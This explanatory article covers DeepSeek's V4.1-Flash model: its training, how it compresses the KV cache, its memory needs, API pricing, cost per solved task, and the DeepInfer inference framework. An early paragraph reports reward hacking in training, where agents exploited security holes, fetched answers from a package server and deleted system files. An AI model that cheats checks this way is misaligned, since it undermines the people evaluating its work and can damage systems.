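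Each task consists of a problem, an environment and a way to check the result. DeepSeek used models to produce these tasks in large numbers. For a programming task, one agent picks a starting point in a real software project and decides what a solution must achieve. Another sets up the project and its tests, and removes traces that would reveal the solution. Several agents then attempt the task while an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. The projects came from public code on GitHub and from the sessions of DeepSeek's employees and outside partners. For office work, DeepSeek built imitations of business software and recreated situations in which earlier models had failed.

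Automatic checks can encourage cheating because a model can earn the reward by passing the check without doing the work. DeepSeek reports that cheating was frequent. Some agents exploited recently published security holes, some obtained answers from a server that distributes software packages, and others crashed their environment by deleting system files. DeepSeek restricted what the agents could access and counted a crash as a failure. It doesn't say how much cheating went undetected, or whether any of it earned a reward.

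Reinforcement learning also taught the model to adjust the length of its reasoning. The instructions contain an effort level *b* between 1 and 100, and during training DeepSeek deducted a penalty from the reward that grew with the number of reasoning tokens. The penalty per token was

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

where k₀ is the penalty at the lowest training level, b_min, and τ sets how fast it falls as the effort level rises. At low effort, extra reasoning has to improve the result considerably to be worth its penalty; at high effort, a small improvement is enough. Training compared an answer only with others at the same effort level, so the model didn't learn simply to prefer short answers. DeepSeek doesn't give the values of k₀ and τ or the levels it used in training.

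DeepSeek publishes results for the effort setting, all from a single version of the model. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and the score on DeepSWE v1.1 from 66.0% to 74.2%, while the model wrote about two and a half times as many tokens. Levels between 60 and 80 produced most of the improvement with less than half the tokens used at the maximum. Since each token goes through all 40 layers, the effort setting can affect the amount of computation more than the encoder-decoder split does.

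In the last stage, DeepSeek combined the abilities of more than 40 specialised models into one. The final model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the specialist in the answer's subject. DeepSeek doesn't say how many tasks or how much computing power it used for reinforcement learning overall.

### What changed in October

The October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, changed only the weights. It uses the same configuration file as the September version, which contains the model's dimensions, and the Hugging Face pages for both list the same architecture label, "deepseek_v41". So everything above about layers, active parameters and image tokens also applies to the update. The results of training differ, including the exact benchmark scores at each effort level.

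DeepSeek says much less about how it trained the update. Its October announcement covers the self-feedback training in one sentence and links to no new technical report. It doesn't explain what the model judged, how DeepSeek turned those judgments into a reward or whether anything else checked the results. According to the September report, the model can inspect screenshots of a web page it has built and correct its mistakes. Training on games and 3D scenes could plausibly work the same way, since ordinary tests can't easily grade them, but this is a guess. A model that grades itself may also reward errors it can't detect, such as a racing game that looks right in a screenshot but is impossible to steer.

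It is also unclear whether DeepSeek continued from the finished September model or returned to the base model and redid the later training. A complete new pretraining run in the 37 days between the releases seems unlikely, and DeepSeek doesn't claim one.

DoNews notes that wish-driven programming starts from very short instructions with little reference material. The first step of such a project therefore has little input and a lot of output, so the encoder-decoder design saves almost no computation there. It saves more once the agent starts to read error messages, documentation and screenshots. DeepSeek reports that the update produces shorter outputs, which would reduce the computation in both kinds of step. But in a step like the 50,000-token example, cutting the output by a fifth would save only 0.4% of the operations.

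## How the model uses less memory and storage

The split between encoder and decoder saves computation on new text. For text it has already processed, the model needs memory and storage to keep the results, which are held in the KV cache. According to DeepSeek's launch announcement, the KV cache of V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD storage that the previous generation's did. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is the fast, expensive memory attached to an AI chip, and an SSD (solid-state drive) is slower and cheaper. The October update has the same dimensions as the September version, so its cache is the same size.

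### What a KV cache holds

The cache holds the keys and values that the attention layers compute from each token. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole prompt for every token of its answer.

Every new token adds the same amount of data, whether the user wrote it or the model did. For a standard model, the amount is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

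The 2 is for one key and one value. Each layer stores its own keys and values because each works with a different version of the token's vector. Each layer also runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The head dimension is the length of each key or value vector that a key-value head stores.

DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model of November 2023 has 95 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and uses 2 bytes per number:

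2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes

That is almost 0.4 MB for a token that takes up about 4 bytes as English text. A context of 100,000 tokens would need 39 GB, more than a quarter of the memory on an Nvidia H200 chip, for one user. (The model could handle only 4,096 tokens, so the problem didn't arise.)

The cache of an active conversation has to be in HBM because the model reads it for every token it writes, and an SSD would be far too slow. If a user asks about a long contract and returns an hour later with another question, keeping the cache in HBM for that hour would take up space that other users need. If the cache were deleted, the model would have to process the contract again. The server therefore saves a copy on an SSD and loads it when a request begins with the same text. DeepSeek keeps these copies for at least 72 hours and charges less for input that it can reuse.

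### What DeepSeek's figures measure

DeepSeek makes three claims about the cache, each with its own basis for comparison:

| Claim | Compared with | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the HBM | V4-Flash, with text of the same length | Long-range entries in use while the model works |
| An eighth of the SSD storage | V4-Flash, with the same workload | Everything the server saves for later requests |
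| 437 times smaller | DeepSeek's first model | Long-range entries per token |

According to the technical report, V4.1-Flash's long-range entries take 890 bytes per token. They therefore take 89 MB for a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.89 GB for a million.

DeepSeek calls these entries "global" because a token can draw on them from anywhere in the text. The figure leaves out the data for short-range attention, which covers the latest 128 tokens in each of the 40 layers. Based on the published dimensions, this data takes up about 2.6 MB per conversation, regardless of length. That is small next to 89 MB, but in texts shorter than about 3,000 tokens, the short-range data takes up more memory than the global entries. A chat of 1,000 tokens therefore needs roughly half as much cache memory as it did with V4-Flash, rather than a quarter.

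The 437-fold figure appears in DeepSeek's Chinese announcement, which compares the cache with the one in its "first-generation model". The technical report calls that model "DeepSeek-V1" and doesn't give its dimensions. It is almost certainly the 67-billion-parameter model, since 389,120 divided by 890 is 437.2.

Part of the difference comes from the number of layers, not from compression. The old model has 95 layers and the new one has 40. With 40 layers, the old model would need 163,840 bytes per token, and the new cache would be 184 times smaller. The old model also has an early form of compression. Its 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so it stores an eighth of what it would if each query head had its own key and value.

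### From shared heads to merged tokens

This sharing of keys and values is called grouped-query attention. The query heads in a group can have different queries, but they all use the same keys.

DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, went further with multi-head latent attention. Each layer stores one short vector per token, and all the heads derive their keys and values from it. Information that doesn't fit in this vector is lost, and training determines what the model keeps.

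V3.2 added sparse attention in 2025. A small scoring component, the indexer, compares the current token with the earlier entries and picks the most relevant ones. This saves computation but not storage, because an entry that isn't selected now may be selected for a later token. The cache also becomes slightly larger, since it has to hold the indexer's own search keys.

DeepSeek began to merge neighbouring tokens in V4. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that most layers alternate between two methods. One merges every 4 tokens into an entry and then selects the most relevant entries, up to 512 in V4-Flash. The other merges every 128 tokens and reads all the resulting entries, which gives the layer a coarse overview of the whole text. A merged entry is a weighted average, with weights that the model computes from the tokens themselves, so a single token no longer has its own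 record. The digits of an invoice number, for example, could be blended with the words around them. V4 also stores the latest 128 tokens unmerged to preserve detail in recent text.

V4 stores most numbers in 1 byte instead of 2. With a million tokens, V4-Flash needs only 7% of V3.2's cache. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, an introduction to the model for developers, puts V4's cache at about 2% of the size of the cache in a model with 8 key-value heads and 2-byte numbers. With V4-Flash's 43 layers, that 2% is roughly 3,500 bytes per token, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claim that V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter as much.

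### What V4.1 shares between layers

V4.1-Flash merges less text into each entry than V4-Flash did. An encoder entry covers two tokens, and a decoder entry covers one. The memory and storage savings come from storing entries for far fewer layers.

Only 4 of the 40 layers compute long-range entries. Three are in the encoder, and each shares its entries with the five layers that follow it. The fourth is the first layer of the decoder, and the other 19 decoder layers use its entries. The two lowest layers of the model have only short-range attention.

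The three encoder layers each store half an entry per token and the decoder layer stores a whole one, for a total of 2.5. V4-Flash stores a little over 5. The tradeoff is that each layer in V4.1-Flash no longer has its own version of the text. Layer 35, for example, still computes its own query, but it applies that query to entries that layer 21 also uses.

Thirty of the layers reuse the 512 entries that an earlier layer selected instead of running their own search. This saves computation but no further storage.

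The entries are also smaller, because V4.1-Flash stores each number in half a byte. Half a byte can represent only 16 values, so the model divides each entry into groups of 16 numbers and gives each group a 1-byte scale factor. Rounding the numbers this way erases small differences between them, so DeepSeek simulated the rounding during post-training to let the model adapt. DeepSeek kept 1-byte numbers for short-range attention, which it found more sensitive to rounding.

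These dimensions are enough to check the 890 bytes, assuming the search keys use the standard version of their format, with one scale factor per 32 numbers:

- Main entry: 512 numbers × ½ byte + 32 bytes of scale factors = 288 bytes
- Search key: 128 numbers × ½ byte + 4 bytes of scale factors = 68 bytes
- Per token: 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes

The result matches DeepSeek's figure exactly. The largest reduction from the old model, by far, is in the number of layers that store something, which falls from 95 to the equivalent of 2.5. The factor of 2 in the standard formula also drops out, because each main entry serves as both key and value.

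The next table compares four generations. The V3.2 figure follows from the 7% above.

| Model | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens | Main way of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67-billion-parameter model | 389,120 | 39 GB | Heads share keys and values |
| V3.2 | about 50,000 | 5 GB | One short vector serves all heads |
| V4-Flash | about 3,500 | 0.35 GB | Merged tokens |
| V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 GB | Layers share entries, half-byte numbers |

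The step from V3.2 to V4-Flash was a factor of 14, much larger than the factor of 4 that V4.1-Flash added.

### Why the SSD saving is larger

The SSD saving is twice the HBM saving because DeepSeek also stopped storing short-range data on SSDs. That data took up nearly half of the saved cache in the V4 system. The remaining long-range entries shrank to a quarter of their size, so the saved cache is now about an eighth as large (½ × ¼ = ⅛).

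The short-range data covers only 128 tokens, but it took up a lot of space because V4 stored it for every layer without merging and saved it twice per turn of a conversation, at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. Based on the published dimensions, each saved copy, or snapshot, takes about 3.2 MB in V4-Flash, as much as the long-range entries for 900 tokens. If a turn adds fewer than about 1,800 tokens, the two snapshots take up more space than the long-range entries it adds. An agent that exchanges short messages with its tools produces many turns this short.

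Most of this data was also useless after a few minutes. A snapshot helps only if the conversation continues from that exact point, and the next turn makes it obsolete. DeepSeek still kept the snapshots for over 72 hours, as it did the long-range entries.

V4.1-Flash keeps the short-range data in a pool that uses 10% of each server's main memory, and deletes it within minutes. DeepSeek has therefore moved some of the data from SSDs to main memory, which the SSD figure doesn't count, but the pool is much smaller than the SSD cache it replaces.

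If a user returns after the short-range data is gone, the model has to reconstruct it. Reconstructing it exactly in V4-Flash would mean reprocessing 5,504 tokens (128 for each of the 43 layers), which DeepSeek found took too much computation in production. In V4.1-Flash, the encoder reprocesses only the last 128 tokens of the saved text, which gives an approximate result. The decoder uses a similar shortcut at the end of a prompt.

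Unlike the decoder's shortcut, this one can have a lasting effect on the saved cache, because the model uses the approximate data to process the user's new text and then saves the long-range entries for that text. Two users with identical conversations could therefore have slightly different caches if one of them took a longer break. DeepSeek says the method "barely compromises response quality" but publishes no scores comparing results with and without it.

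The reduction to an eighth also depends on how people use the service. If short-range data had made up only a fifth of the saved cache, the same changes would have reduced the total to a fifth, not an eighth. Outsiders can check the HBM figure from the model's dimensions, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's description of its own traffic for the SSD figure.

### Accuracy in long texts

A smaller cache is a poor bargain if the model can no longer find what it needs. DeepSeek did test this for V4. On MRCR, a retrieval test from OpenAI, a long conversation contains several very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. CorpusQA asks questions about large collections of documents. These are the scores with about a million tokens of text:

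| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

Both V4 models beat Google's model and lost clearly to Anthropic's. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and worsened beyond that. The results also depended heavily on reasoning. With reasoning turned off, V4-Flash scored only 37.5 on MRCR. This may be because a model selects new entries for every token it writes, so a long chain of reasoning gives it many chances to find the right passage.

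DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash includes neither test. Its only benchmark devoted to long texts is LongBench-V2, on which the base model did about as well as V4-Flash. That is some evidence against a severe loss, but the test has only 503 questions, so chance could easily shift a score by 2 points. The new model's size and training data could also hide some damage from the smaller cache. A fair test would compare the V4 and V4.1 caches in otherwise identical models.

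DeepSeek reports that agents kept improving on very long tasks when it extended their context to a million tokens during reinforcement learning, which is indirect evidence that the model makes some use of the extra context. But an agent can do well without remembering everything, because it can reopen a file to check what was in it. When a user pastes 800 pages into a chat and asks one question, the model may not get to search the text again.

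V4.1-Flash has dropped the layers that merged 128 tokens at a time, so no layer has an overview of the whole text any more. Each decoder layer uses 512 long-range entries, each covering one token. In V4-Flash, 512 entries covered about 2,000 tokens, though in less detail. Errors are therefore probably more likely when the model has to notice a theme that runs through a whole book than when it has to copy an exact figure from a known place.

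The decoder also narrows its search early. Its first layer scores the entire text and picks up to 2,048 blocks of 8 entries each, or 16,384 candidates. The four later decoder layers that make their own selections can choose only from these candidates. In a million-token text, the candidates are 1.6% of the total. If the first layer leaves out the relevant clause of a contract, no later decoder layer can retrieve it for that token, but the search starts again with the next token.

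DeepSeek trained the model with this restriction in place and plans more stress testing in areas including retrieval from long texts. Until DeepSeek or someone else publishes MRCR results for V4.1-Flash, the claim that compression barely reduces performance is plausible but poorly supported for texts of several hundred thousand tokens.

### The memory the weights still need

A server has to keep the model's weights in memory as well as the cache. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026) compares the weights to the machines in a factory and the cache to the work on its benches. Each new user adds to the cache but not to the weights, just as a new customer needs bench space but no new machines. DeepSeek has made the cache more compact, but it has also made the weights much larger.

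According to vLLM's guide, the weights take up about 511 GB, as much as the long-range caches of roughly 550 conversations at the full context length. The experts account for about 280 GB and the Engram tables for nearly 200 GB. Each token uses only a few experts, but all of them have to be available because the next token may need different ones. The Engram tables can be stored in a server's main memory instead of HBM, since the model reads only a few rows per token and can fetch them in advance.

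The guide concludes that the weights and the number of simultaneous requests, not the cache, limit a server's capacity. In one of its examples, someone tried to run the model on two AMD MI300X chips with 192 GB each, with the Engram tables already in main memory. The software calculated that minus 13.5 GiB was left for the cache and did not start. Helix, a company that develops software for running AI models, also found while planning that the weights were too large for the two copies it wanted to run on its hardware.

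The guide's figures also show that users don't automatically get a cache of 890 bytes per token. On four H200 chips, it reports about 41 GB per chip for the cache, enough for some 20 million tokens, or about 2,100 bytes per token. The guide's settings for newer Nvidia chips store the cache in 1-byte numbers, and the same setting on the H200 would explain much of the difference. Even so, 20 million tokens is enough for 200 contexts of 100,000 tokens.

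V4.1-Flash saves memory overall only if enough people share a server. V4-Flash had 284 billion parameters, most of them stored in half a byte each, so its weights need roughly 155 GB. The new model's weights need about 315 GB without the Engram tables, which is 160 GB more. Its smaller cache saves about 2,600 bytes per token, so it offsets the larger weights once a copy of the model holds some 60 million tokens in its cache, or 600 contexts of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek's own service may well reach that level, but a company that runs the model for a department of thirty people probably won't, and would need more memory than it did with V4-Flash.

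The weights can limit speed as well as capacity, because a chip has to read the ones it uses from memory for each token it generates. For a single conversation, the chip reads about 12 GB of weights per output token but less than 0.2 GB of cache, even with a million tokens of context. Serving more users at once reduces the weights read per token, because users can share each read, but the saving is limited because they also need different experts. If 100 conversations each generate a token at the same moment and their experts are chosen independently, together they use about four-fifths of all the experts, and the chips still read over 2 GB of weights per token. At that scale, storing the weights in fewer bits or using fewer experts per token would make the model faster, while shrinking the cache further would hardly affect speed.

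## What an agent task costs

Outside peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs $0.003 per million input tokens that DeepSeek's API finds in its cache, $0.15 per million other input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. All three prices double during peak hours.

Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which is the working day in Beijing minus a two-hour lunch break. DeepSeek at first charged peak prices at weekends too but then stopped, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. Only 35 of the week's 168 hours are now peak hours. An office in New York pays no peak prices during its working day, and one in London pays them only for the first hour or two.

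These prices date from 10 September 2026. Until mid-August, V4-Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens at any hour. On 16 August, DeepSeek introduced peak pricing and raised this to $1.32 at peak and half that at other times, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). DeepSeek then lowered prices with V4.1-Flash. The table compares off-peak prices per million tokens, with those for V4-Flash taken from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* as it stood on 8 September.

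| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.007 | $0.003 | 57% |
| Other input | $0.22 | $0.15 | 32% |
| Output | $0.66 | $0.60 | 9% |

The price cuts roughly match the engineering changes. Cached input, whose storage needs had shrunk to an eighth of their previous size, got the largest cut. Output got the smallest, and the new model uses more parameters per output token than V4-Flash did. Even after the cut, off-peak output costs more than twice what it did in early August.

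The October update left these prices alone, and DeepSeek's change log lists no later change to them up to 16 November.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug over many calls to the model. The calls total 2 million input tokens, 91.5% of which are cache hits, and 20,000 output tokens.

| | Tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,830,000 | $0.0055 | $0.0110 |
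| Other input | 170,000 | $0.0255 | $0.0510 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.0120 | $0.0240 |
| Total | | $0.0430 | $0.0860 |

The 170,000 tokens of new input make up well over half of the bill, and the 1.83 million cached tokens only an eighth. If just half of the input came from the cache, the off-peak calculation would be

1 million × $0.003 + 1 million × $0.15 + 20,000 × $0.60 (all per million) = $0.003 + $0.150 + $0.012 = $0.165

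That is almost four times as much for the same work. With no cache hits, the task would cost $0.312. Each percentage-point drop in the cache hit rate adds about $0.003, or 7% of the original bill.

A hit rate of 91.5% is realistic for an agent because each call repeats everything before it. If every call adds the same amount of text, the first prompt is one unit long, the second is two, and so on. After *n* calls the total input is n(n + 1)/2 units, of which only *n* are new, so the share of new input is 2/(n + 1). For 23 calls this is 8.3%, close to the 8.5% in the example. Each call would add about 7,200 tokens, and the last prompt would be about 167,000 tokens.

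By the same formula, an agent that makes 100 calls gets 98% of its input from the cache, but it also reads far more input in total. DeepSeek wrote in its September announcement that cache-hit charges often account for a large share of agent costs. At DeepSeek's prices, this happens only in long tasks, because the total charge for cached input doesn't match the total for new input until the 101st call. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, noted in July that most providers discount cached input by 90%, while DeepSeek discounts it by about 98%. With a 90% discount, the two totals would be equal after 21 calls.

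### What counts as a cache hit

When a prompt begins with the same tokens as text that DeepSeek has already processed and stored, those tokens are cache hits. Everything after the first difference counts as new, even if it repeats the earlier text word for word, because the stored results for each token depend on the tokens before it.

An agent's prompt usually starts with instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the history of the task. Adding text at the end keeps the cache intact. If the first line of the instructions includes the current time, the whole prompt counts as new whenever the time changes. If the tools are listed in a different order, everything from the first moved tool onward counts as new. In the example above, one such change before the last call would turn about 159,000 cached tokens into new ones and add $0.023, more than half the cost of the whole task. Developers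 can avoid this by putting anything that changes at the end.

Deleting clutter from the history can also cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 useless tokens near the start of a 160,000-token history. The next call must process the remaining 150,000 as new input, which costs an extra $0.022. Each later call saves $0.00003, so the deletion pays for itself after about 735 calls. It may still be worthwhile if the context window is nearly full or the clutter is making the model's output worse.

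An unchanged prompt can still miss the cache. New weights compute different keys and values, so the October version presumably couldn't use results cached by the September version. Each company that hosts the model also keeps its own cache, so spreading one agent's calls over several hosts can lower the hit rate.

### Shorter outputs at the same price

Cutting the output by a fifth would save $0.0024 in the worked example, or under 6%. The saving is larger when the model reasons at length. Artificial Analysis runs models through an index of ten tests and calculates an average cost per task at peak prices. In its comparison *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*, the September version wrote 89,000 tokens per task at its highest reasoning setting. At $1.20 per million, those tokens cost $0.107, about 40% of the $0.27 total.

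Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* has the corresponding figures for the October update.

| | September version | October update |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens for the whole index | 253 million | 210 million |
| Cost per task | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| Output tokens per second | 209 | 230 |
| Index score | 39 | 45 |

As DeepSeek claims, the update produces shorter outputs. They fell by 17%, but a task costs only a cent less. Output was 40% of the bill, so the saving should be about 7%, or two cents, and rounding could account for the difference. The gain on the index is more noticeable, as customers get six more points for about the same money. The model still uses more tokens than the median for comparable open-weight models, which is 140 million.

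DeepSeek also said that the update finishes tasks sooner. Writing 17% fewer tokens at a 10% higher speed would shorten the writing time by about a quarter. But the speed also depends on DeepSeek's servers, and it varies a lot. For the September version, one Artificial Analysis comparison gives 312 seconds of writing time per task, and another, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, gives 414. A 10% difference in speed could therefore come from a lighter load on the servers.

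The number of tokens can affect the cost of a task more than the price of each token. Vals AI (2026), another testing company, put the September version's list prices at two to four times those of V4-Flash, but found that it cost less per test on most agent benchmarks because it needed far fewer tokens to finish.

### The same task on American models

Franzen collected other companies' list prices when V4.1-Flash came out. The table applies them to the worked example, assuming the usual 90% discount on cached input for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It excludes any extra charge for writing to the cache.

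| Model | Cached input, per million | Other input | Output | Task with 91.5% hits | Task with 50% hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.043 | $0.165 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.086 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 (assumed) | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.095 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.075 (assumed) | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.34 | $0.90 |
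| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $1.81 | $4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $2.27 | $6.00 |

These are prices from September 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

Off-peak, V4.1-Flash costs about 1/42 as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on this task and 1/53 as much as Claude Opus 5. Franzen's example makes the gap look wider because it counts only cached input. Reading 500,000 cached tokens 100 times costs $0.15 with V4.1-Flash, against $20 and $25 with the two American models. Agents also need new input and output, where DeepSeek's price advantage is smaller.

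DeepSeek is far cheaper than the leading American models, but not always cheaper than the smaller ones. At peak hours, OpenAI's small model, Luna, costs only a tenth more than V4.1-Flash with 91.5% cache hits, and is the cheaper of the two with 50%. Meta's list price for the "Contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.3, at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, is lower than even DeepSeek's off-peak price.

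The table also uses the same token count for every model, but actual counts would probably differ because models divide text into tokens differently, reason at different lengths and take different numbers of steps. Measured costs include these differences. On Artificial Analysis' index, xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $1.04 per task, compared with $0.27 for the September version of V4.1-Flash, which had a similar score.

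### Cost per solved task

Cheap attempts can still make a solved task expensive if most of them fail. If an attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the average cost per solved task is *C*/*p*.

In September, V4.1-Flash scored 57.86% on Vals AI's index and cost $0.303 per test. If the score is treated as a success rate, that is $0.52 per solved task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored almost the same (57.81%) but cost $6.47 per test, or $11.19 per solved task.

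A more expensive model costs less per solved task if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its price. In the worked example, Claude Opus 5 costs 53 times as much as V4.1-Flash. If Opus 5 succeeded 90% of the time, V4.1-Flash would cost more per solved task only if it succeeded less than 2% of the time. At peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs more per solved task than Luna if its success rate is less than about 91% of Luna's.

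But tokens are often the smallest expense. Aleinikov recommends comparing the money spent per accepted result, including retries and tools. Ten searches with DeepSeek's search engine add $0.0075, a sixth of the off-peak bill. A person's time adds much more. Suppose that someone spends five minutes checking each attempt, which costs $5, and that V4.1-Flash succeeds 60% of the time and Claude Opus 5 90% (both rates are invented):

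- V4.1-Flash: ($0.043 + $5) / 0.6 = $8.41 per solved task
- Claude Opus 5: ($2.265 + $5) / 0.9 = $8.07 per solved task

The model with the higher price now has a slightly lower total cost. At these success rates, its total is lower whenever checking an attempt costs more than about $4.40. If automatic tests do the checking for almost nothing, V4.1-Flash is much cheaper, at $0.07 against $2.52.

The formula assumes that each retry has the same chance of success. In practice, a model may solve 60% of tasks every time and the other 40% never, in which case retries don't help. Where failures are easy to detect, it makes more sense to try V4.1-Flash first and send only the tasks it fails to Claude Opus 5. With the same invented rates, this costs $0.043 + 0.4 × $2.265 = $0.95 per task, less than half the cost of sending every task to Claude Opus 5.

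### Other hosts and one's own servers

Because the weights are open, customers don't have to buy from DeepSeek. OpenRouter's page on V4.1-Flash listed 29 companies hosting the model on 23 November. Many of them, including Together and Fireworks, charged $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, the same as DeepSeek's peak price. In Merge's comparison of nine vendors, six charged the same price at all hours. DeepSeek therefore charges half as much as many of its competitors for most of the week, and the same as them during peak hours, such as Tuesday morning in Beijing.

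The price of cached input is worth comparing first. The host Mancer charged $0.20 for input and $0.75 for output, well below DeepSeek's peak prices, but its $0.05 charge for cached input would bring the worked example to $0.14, against $0.086 from DeepSeek at peak. DeepInfra, with a 30% discount, would have charged $0.040 for the same task, slightly less than DeepSeek off-peak.

Someone who runs the weights on their own servers pays for hardware by the hour, whether or not anyone uses it, so the cost per task depends on how busy the machine is. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* criticizes DeepSeek for publishing neither a hardware requirement nor a speed in tokens per second, which makes that cost hard to estimate in advance. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells access to AI models and so has an interest in the answer, puts the practical minimum at a server with eight chips.

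If such a server cost $24 an hour (assuming $3 per chip), it would have to complete about 560 tasks like the worked example every hour to match DeepSeek's off-peak price, or half as many to match the peak price. The off-peak figure would require processing about 26,000 new input tokens and writing 3,100 output tokens every second, day and night. A company with fewer tasks would pay more per task than DeepSeek charges, though it might accept that to keep its data on its own machines or to stay on one version of the model.

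## The software and chips that run the model

A company that downloads the V4.1-Flash weights still needs an inference framework to offer the model as a service. The framework is a program that divides inference, the work of answering requests with a trained model, among chips. DeepSeek published its own framework, DeepInfer, on 20 October 2026, three days after the October update. On 1 December it added the code it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips.

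### From a request to an answer

The framework groups requests into a batch so that the chip can read the weights from memory once per step for all of them. At each step, the chip generates one token for every request in the batch. Between steps, the framework removes finished requests and adds new ones.

Processing more requests at once makes each token cheaper but each answer slower. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an outside contributor's article in 钛媒体, gives speeds read off DeepSeek's charts. An Ascend 950DT chip generates about 2,700 tokens per second with 8 simultaneous requests, or 340 per request. With 256 requests, it generates 9,900, or 39 per request. If the chip's hourly cost stays the same, the cost per token falls by almost three-quarters, but an answer takes nearly nine times as long.

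The framework also decides where to put the experts. In DeepSeek's writing tests, 64 chips share the model, and each holds 6 of the 384 experts in every layer. In each of the 40 layers, the framework sends a token's vector to the chips that hold the 6 experts chosen for that token, then collects the results.

All this traffic makes the batches more effective. If each of the 64 chips handles 64 requests, a step involves 4,096 tokens. Each token uses 6 experts per layer, so an average expert receives 4,096 × 6 / 384 = 64 tokens, and its chip reads the expert's parameters once for all 64. A single chip that held the whole model and handled 64 requests alone would read each expert for an average of one token. However, every chip has to wait for the one with the most popular experts, and using more chips requires more communication. According to DeepSeek's deployment notes, quoted by 钛媒体, spreading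 the experts further stops helping once memory speed is no longer the bottleneck.

When the model reads input, DeepSeek spreads the experts over as few chips as memory allows, from 2 to 8. Each chip handles thousands of tokens at once, so each expert still has plenty of tokens to process.

This is one reason to read input and write output on separate machines. Another is that reading would interrupt writing on a shared machine. An Ascend chip reads about 26,000 new tokens per second, so a 50,000-token file occupies one chip for nearly two seconds. If that chip were also writing answers, everyone in its batch could see their text stop for that long. With separate machines the writing continues, but the reading machine has to send the compressed cache across the network. For 100,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash's cache is only about 90 MB.

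The framework also moves saved caches from SSDs back into HBM when a conversation continues. 钛媒体, citing a DeepSeek article on caching, reports that short-range data lasts about 180 seconds but still serves over 98% of the requests for it, and that long-range entries last three to seven days. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that machines can reuse one another's results, so a returning user doesn't have to reach the same server.

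The ordinary processor that organises all this can cause delays. If it starts preparing a batch only after the previous one is finished, the expensive chips sit idle until the new batch is ready. DeepInfer prepares the next batch while the chips are still working on the current one.

### What DeepSeek opened in October

DeepInfer includes the engine that runs the model and the fast low-level routines the engine depends on. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also released deepseek-recipe, which converts between common API message formats and the model's tokens. This makes it easier for other hosts to match the model's behaviour on DeepSeek's own API.

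In April 2025, DeepSeek declined to publish its full engine, saying that it was an early offshoot of vLLM tied to the company's internal cluster tools and that a small research team couldn't maintain a large open-source project. *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026) reports that the October release left out the code for managing the KV cache and balancing the load because both remain closely tied to DeepSeek's own systems. DeepSeek described how they work in a blog post instead. Operators also have to set up the split between reading and writing machines themselves, although most of the engine work for it is in place.

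DeepInfer is much narrower in scope than vLLM. It runs only V4.1-Flash and loads the October version by default. It supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950, but not Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H200. vLLM's guide also covers running V4.1-Flash on the H200 and on AMD chips. *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to add its future models to DeepInfer. But a company that wants one framework for models from several developers has little reason to switch from vLLM.

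DeepInfer's advantage is that DeepSeek has adapted it closely to this model. For example, the small module that drafts five tokens at a time also estimates which of them the main model will accept, and the main model checks only the promising ones. This cuts the drafted tokens to check by about 30%. DeepSeek estimates that it raises total output by 4% to 7% at its usual load. The gain is small because checking drafts is only part of the work.

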